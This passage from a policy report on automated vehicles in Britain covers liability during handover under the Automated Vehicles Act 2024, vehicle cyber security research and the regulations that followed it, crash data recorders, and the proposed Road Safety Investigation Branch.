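| Before a transition demand | The authorised self-driving entity. The user-in-charge is immune from offences arising from the driving. |
| During the transition period | The same, until the user takes control. |
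| After the user takes control | The user, except for an offence that results from what the vehicle did earlier and that careful and competent driving could not have avoided. |
| After the period ends with no response | The user, except for an offence that results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with the lack of response. |

The exception in the last row differs from the government's 2021 position on lane keeping systems, which was that the driver became responsible as soon as a demand timed out, even while the car was still bringing itself to a stop. Under the Act, a sleeping or unconscious user still loses the general immunity, but is not responsible if the car handles the situation badly.

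Users-in-charge must always stay awake in the driving seat, hold a licence and be within the alcohol limit. They may watch a built-in screen, which switches off when a demand to take back control begins, but may not use a mobile phone. The phone ban will be hard to enforce if the Nottingham commuters were typical. The licence rule excludes many of the people who the IET's 2014 guests thought had most to gain from automated vehicles, including disabled people who can't drive.

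The scheme depends on people knowing which kind of car they have. CIHT, the highways institution, warned that owners of cars sold with names such as "auto-pilot" may not realise they are still responsible for the driving at all times.

The Act leaves the length of the transition period to later rules. The call for evidence that closed in March 2026 asked whether there should be a fixed minimum, whether it should vary with the situation or the user, and whether all makes of car should signal a demand to take over in the same way. The draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum either, and each manufacturer would have to justify its own figure in its safety case.

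### Which handovers the IET's objection rules out

The panels' doubts are about relying on a human to rescue a system that can no longer cope. This objection applies fully to a car that will crash unless someone acts, and a longer warning would not remove it, since some people will always miss the warning. If the car can reach a safe place by itself, the objection does not apply, because a driver who ignores the demand to take over will be late but not in danger.

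A car that stops in a live motorway lane falls between these cases. It has avoided the immediate danger but may have put the traffic behind at risk, and the occupant may have to act to end that risk. Safety still depends partly on the human here, so the objection has some force.

It should also extend to people who respond too soon, a case the panels did not discuss. A safe stop protects a driver who does nothing, but not one who takes the wheel while still wearing reading glasses. Under the Act, that person is the driver again and has only a narrow defence if something goes wrong. Highways England, which ran the motorways, proposed in its response to the Law Commissions that the car should offer control and keep driving until the human has clearly confirmed the handover. Such a system would also have to let people intervene when the car was making a mistake, or it would repeat the 737 MAX's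 failure.

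## Cyber security and crash investigation

Functional safety deals mainly with accidental failures, but an attacker can make a connected car malfunction even when none of its parts has failed. After a crash, it may be hard to tell an attack from a software fault or a driver's mistake. The IET first addressed both problems in the IET/KTN cyber security review.

### Why cars obeyed false messages

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which run the engine, brakes, steering, locks and dashboard. Many of them exchange messages over shared wires known as the controller area network (CAN), using a protocol that Bosch developed in 1983. Every unit on the wires receives every message. Each message has a label that shows what it is about and how urgent it is, but nothing proves who sent it. The units check whether a message was garbled on the way, which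 catches errors caused by electrical noise but not false messages in the right format.

The design of the CAN network made sense when only the manufacturer's own parts were connected to it, but it became a weakness once cars also had Bluetooth, mobile data and internet-connected dashboards. Roy Isbell of the University of Warwick, whose views appear in the review, thought it essential to protect every point where the network connects to the outside world. Changing the network itself is harder, because a classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for a code proving its origin.

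In 2010, a team from the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington connected a computer by cable to a test car's servicing port and sent the car their own messages. In laboratory and road tests, they disabled the brakes, braked individual wheels and stopped the engine, whatever the driver did. In 2011, the same team reported that an attacker could also get in without a cable, for example through Bluetooth or the car's mobile connection.

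Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, attracted much more press attention with conference presentations in 2013 and 2014. They also used cables to take over some steering functions in two makes of car and to make a fuel gauge read empty while someone was driving. The IET/KTN thought the media had based a lot of coverage on a few one-off projects. An American carmakers' association said in 2014 that nobody had yet hacked a vehicle in use on the road.

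The cable experiments prove that an intruder who is already inside a car's network can command the car, but they are weak evidence of how easily a stranger could get in. The 2011 work is more worrying on that point, and Miller and Valasek supported it in July 2015 by taking control of a moving Jeep from miles away over its mobile connection. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

Most attackers would probably want something other than a crash. The review lists data theft, extortion, freight theft and immobilising vehicles among the motives. It also identifies owners as a possible source of trouble, since anyone who alters engine software for more power is tampering with a safety-related system. Attackers could also stop traffic in a large part of a city without attacking the cars themselves, by jamming satellite navigation or attacking roadside equipment.

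### Safety and security together

The review's main argument is that functional safety and cyber security depend on each other, although their integration was "barely at an embryonic stage". The car industry had a scale for rating safety hazards, but it was unclear how the scale should account for deliberate threats.

Safety engineers often rely on faults being rare and independent. If two sensors each seldom fail, both will almost never fail in the same second. But an attacker can make them fail together at a chosen moment. Security measures can also create hazards. For example, a brake controller that rejects every message it cannot verify might ignore a genuine command. Safety and security engineers therefore need to settle such designs together.

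The IET/KTN review made six recommendations for further discussion and study, but offered no technical remedies. The most substantial idea was a working party, because the code of practice it might have produced would have covered engineering, security, privacy, law and ethics together. The programme was modest, given that the review described how researchers had disabled a car's brakes.

The review asked whether the owner, the manufacturer or the dealer should keep a car's software up to date, and who would be liable if an owner's modification caused a crash. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 later gave a partial answer for self-driving vehicles. An insurer may refuse or limit payment for an insured person's own injuries if the crash resulted from a software change that the policy prohibited and that person made or knew about. The same applies if they failed to install an update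 that they should have known was safety-critical.

### From a call for standards to binding rules

When the IET called for cyber safety standards in 2017, it exaggerated by writing that none yet existed for control systems, software development or communications. ISO 26262 had covered faults in control software since 2011, and SAE International had published a guidebook on vehicle cyber security in 2016. However, the industry had no binding requirement to protect cars against attack.

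By 2021 the IET panels were asking for a review of existing standards and investment to fix any shortcomings. They also noted that Britain's annual vehicle inspection concentrates on mechanical parts and does not check for software modifications or cyber security problems, so a car could pass even if its software was vulnerable to tampering.

The IET's *Code of Practice: Cyber Security and Safety* is its most direct response to the problem of integrating safety and security. It sets out principles to help specialists in the two fields work together, and is for engineers and managers responsible for safety-related systems in any industry. It goes further than the 2015 review's proposals for discussion, but it is voluntary and not specific to cars.

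The United Nations set the binding rules in Regulations 155 and 156, which entered into force in January 2021. The European Union has applied both to all new cars since July 2024.

| Document | What it requires |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | The manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cyber risks from design until after sale. It must assess and test each vehicle type, monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. |
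| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer must control software updates, protect them from tampering, record which version each vehicle type uses and check whether an update affects safety or the vehicle's approval. |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Engineers following this voluntary standard must analyse threats and manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. |

Regulation 155's list of protections includes verifying that messages a vehicle receives are genuine, which addresses the weakness that the early researchers exploited. The regulation leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. ISO/SAE 21434 brings cyber security and functional safety closer together by having engineers rate an attack's effect on safety as well as on money, operations and privacy. It also requires cyber security teams to exchange information with related disciplines such as functional safety.

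On paper, the integration of safety and security is well past its early stages. In practice, the hardest conflict is over how quickly to fix security flaws. A security team that finds a serious flaw wants to fix it within days, while a safety team wants time to show that the fix has not changed how the car drives. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to check this, but no regulation can speed up the check.

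In late 2026, the government still had to decide under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 what security evidence a company must provide, how long it must supply updates, and what should happen to a self-driving car that no longer receives them. The last question could affect many owners, because cars often stay in use for longer than other consumer devices receive software updates.

### What a crash recorder can reveal

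The IET/KTN review raised the question of how investigators could tell whether a software malfunction had contributed to a crash if the car had no data recorder like an aircraft's black box. It expressed concern that drivers might then have to prove that their cars had been roadworthy.

In 2021 the IET panels found that trains, ships and aircraft had dedicated recorders, but most road vehicles did not. Airbag systems and eCall, which automatically phones the emergency services after a serious crash, preserved some data. In January 2026 the Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* listed event data recorders among 18 technologies that the government proposed to require in certain categories of new vehicle.

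These recorders would answer only part of the question. A typical one stores about five seconds of data before a crash, including speed, braking and seat belt use, whereas a large airliner's recorder keeps at least 25 hours of flight data. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate log of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. That log can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the software failed to brake for a cyclist. To establish why, investigators need the sensor data and the software's record of what it detected, which perhaps only the manufacturer can retrieve and interpret.

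Cyber attacks make crashes harder to investigate. A recorder may show that the brakes came on but not whether the command was genuine, so investigators would also need security logs and the exact software version. Recording more data would help them, but more data could then be stolen, including the car's past locations.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

Data is of little use unless someone can demand and interpret it. The IET panels argued that investigation branches had contributed "massively" to safety in rail, air and shipping, and that many lessons from road crashes would be lost unless the Department for Transport set up an equivalent. They wanted it to bring together expertise on vehicle crashes scattered among many organisations.

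Britain has had an air accident investigation branch since 1915, a marine one since 1989 and a rail one since 2005. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigates independently to improve safety and inform the industry and the public. It also examines control system failures. One recent preliminary examination concerned a "wrong side failure" (one that leaves equipment in a less safe state) in the European Train Control System near Welshpool in September 2026.

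Inspectors at an accident investigation branch collect evidence, work out how equipment, people and organisations contributed to an accident, and publish recommendations to prevent another. They do not decide who was guilty or who should pay. They can require people to cooperate, but the law restricts the release of witness statements, so a signaller or engineer can admit a mistake with less fear that the police will use the admission. Others can still ask the High Court to order disclosure.

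The branches also benefit from reports of near misses. The panels described a confidential reporting service on the railways and a no-blame system in aviation, under which regulators do not hold reports against the people who make them. Car makers have less reason to be open about near misses, since a report might lead to a recall or help a competitor.

An American case illustrates the difference between finding causes and assigning blame. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates selected road crashes as well as other transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross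 outside marked crossings.

The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also found that Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight contributed. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but the Board's findings could help other companies avoid the same design error.

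### Three versions of a British road branch

The IET panels were joining an existing campaign for a road crash investigation branch. Road safety charities and the heads of the existing branches had been calling for one for 20 years, according to the Department for Transport's *Deepening our understanding of road traffic collisions*. In 2018 the department gave £480,000 to a pilot project, to which National Highways added £300,000. The RAC Foundation's *Road collision investigation project final report* (2022) backed a no-blame branch that would be independent of police and ministers and adapted to the different conditions on the roads.

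The government agreed in 2022 to create a wider investigation branch, then changed its mind. In *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport*, Opperman (2024) told the Victims' Commissioner that the department would investigate incidents involving automated vehicles but would not create the wider branch "at this time", saying it needed to focus on future technologies. The 2024 Act accordingly provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles.

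The wider branch returned in the January 2026 strategy in a different form. The Department for Transport now plans a "data-led" Road Safety Investigation Branch that will look for patterns across linked police, health and research data instead of attending every scene. The three versions would treat the same crash differently:

| Crash | IET's proposed branch | 2024 Act inspectors | Branch planned in 2026 |
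|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Could investigate | No | As part of a pattern |
| Car with driver assistance | Could investigate | No | As part of a pattern |
| Authorised self-driving car | Could investigate | Could investigate | As part of a pattern |
| Ordinary connected car under cyber attack | Could investigate | No | Only if the data reveal a pattern |

Looking for patterns works well for most road crashes. If hundreds of people die at similar rural junctions, comparing those crashes will probably reveal more than examining one of them for a year. When software may be at fault, investigators may need to examine a single crash in depth, because it could reveal a defect in every car running the same version. A police form is unlikely to record that defect, and more crashes would have to happen before a pattern appeared.

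The 2024 Act's inspectors can take that approach for authorised vehicles, but cars with driver assistance fall outside their remit. These cars are already common, and they combine complex software with a human who may be paying too little attention. Their exclusion is the strongest remaining reason for the broader branch the IET wanted.

Progress since January has been slow. In *Road Safety Investigation Branch*, a ministerial answer to Parliament on 8 June, Greenwood (2026) said the operating model was still undecided and a report on the options was due by the end of the month. The Department for Transport had commissioned that work in November 2025. Its contract notice from the same month, *Road Safety Analytics Unit Discovery* (2025), appears to describe the same project, and the title suggests a team of analysts more than a counterpart to RAIB. Highways' *Official figures show patchy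 progress road safety* reported that, at the end of July, the department could not give a launch date and planned to consult road safety organisations in the autumn.

A lack of legal powers may be the biggest obstacle. In 2022 the department concluded that a branch would need primary legislation to obtain and protect evidence. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, said in the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the King's Speech had included none of the legislation the road safety strategy needed. He also said that the branch's form, resources and access to data were unclear. Without the power to demand a manufacturer's records, a branch could count crashes involving a model but might be unable to explain them.

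### Cost and overlap with the police

The Department for Transport's *Creation of a Road Safety Investigation Branch* (2022) put the net cost of the earlier plan at £61.3 million over 20 years. It gave the benefits no monetary value because nobody could predict what the branch would recommend or whether ministers would act on it, so the figure reflects only costs.

On a rough calculation, the branch would cover its cost if it prevented about four deaths a year from 2027 to 2041. That is only about one in 400 of Britain's road deaths, which totalled 1,538 in 2025. The calculation uses the IET report's value of about £1.55 million for each prevented death and the department's discount rate of 3.5% a year, and it assumes no benefits before 2027, as the department expected. It leaves out prevented injuries, which would strengthen the case for the branch, and the cost of carrying out the branch's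 recommendations, which could weaken it considerably. The 2026 version may also cost a different amount.

A road branch would have to be selective. The marine branch investigates about 1.8% of the incidents reported to it. Investigating the same proportion of road deaths and serious injuries would mean 551 investigations a year, far more than the department expected a road branch to manage. The department estimated that even at that rate, data requests would cost businesses about £561,000 a year and the police about £170,000.

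The police already investigate fatal and serious crashes, so a new branch might duplicate their work. The Department for Transport called the two roles "different but complementary", because the police look for offences and the branch would look for lessons. *Road Safety Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Keoghs, says that witnesses to the Transport Committee made a similar distinction and that almost all supported a branch.

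That answers the objection in principle, but the branch and the police may still want the same damaged car or the same witness on the same day. They would need to agree on who preserves the evidence and how they share it, especially if testing could alter the car's software. They could also disagree over protected statements when a witness tells the branch something the police want to know. The existing branches handle similar conflicts, although they investigate far fewer cases than the police do on the roads.

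The government could save money by expanding an existing branch. The department rejected this in 2022 because it expected little overlap in skills. In the same assessment, however, it predicted that automation would make road crashes more like accidents in other sectors, where people interact with complex control systems. Specialists in software and human factors could work across several branches, even if specialists in tyres and junctions could not. That would also fit the IET panels' aim of sharing scarce expertise between forms of transport.
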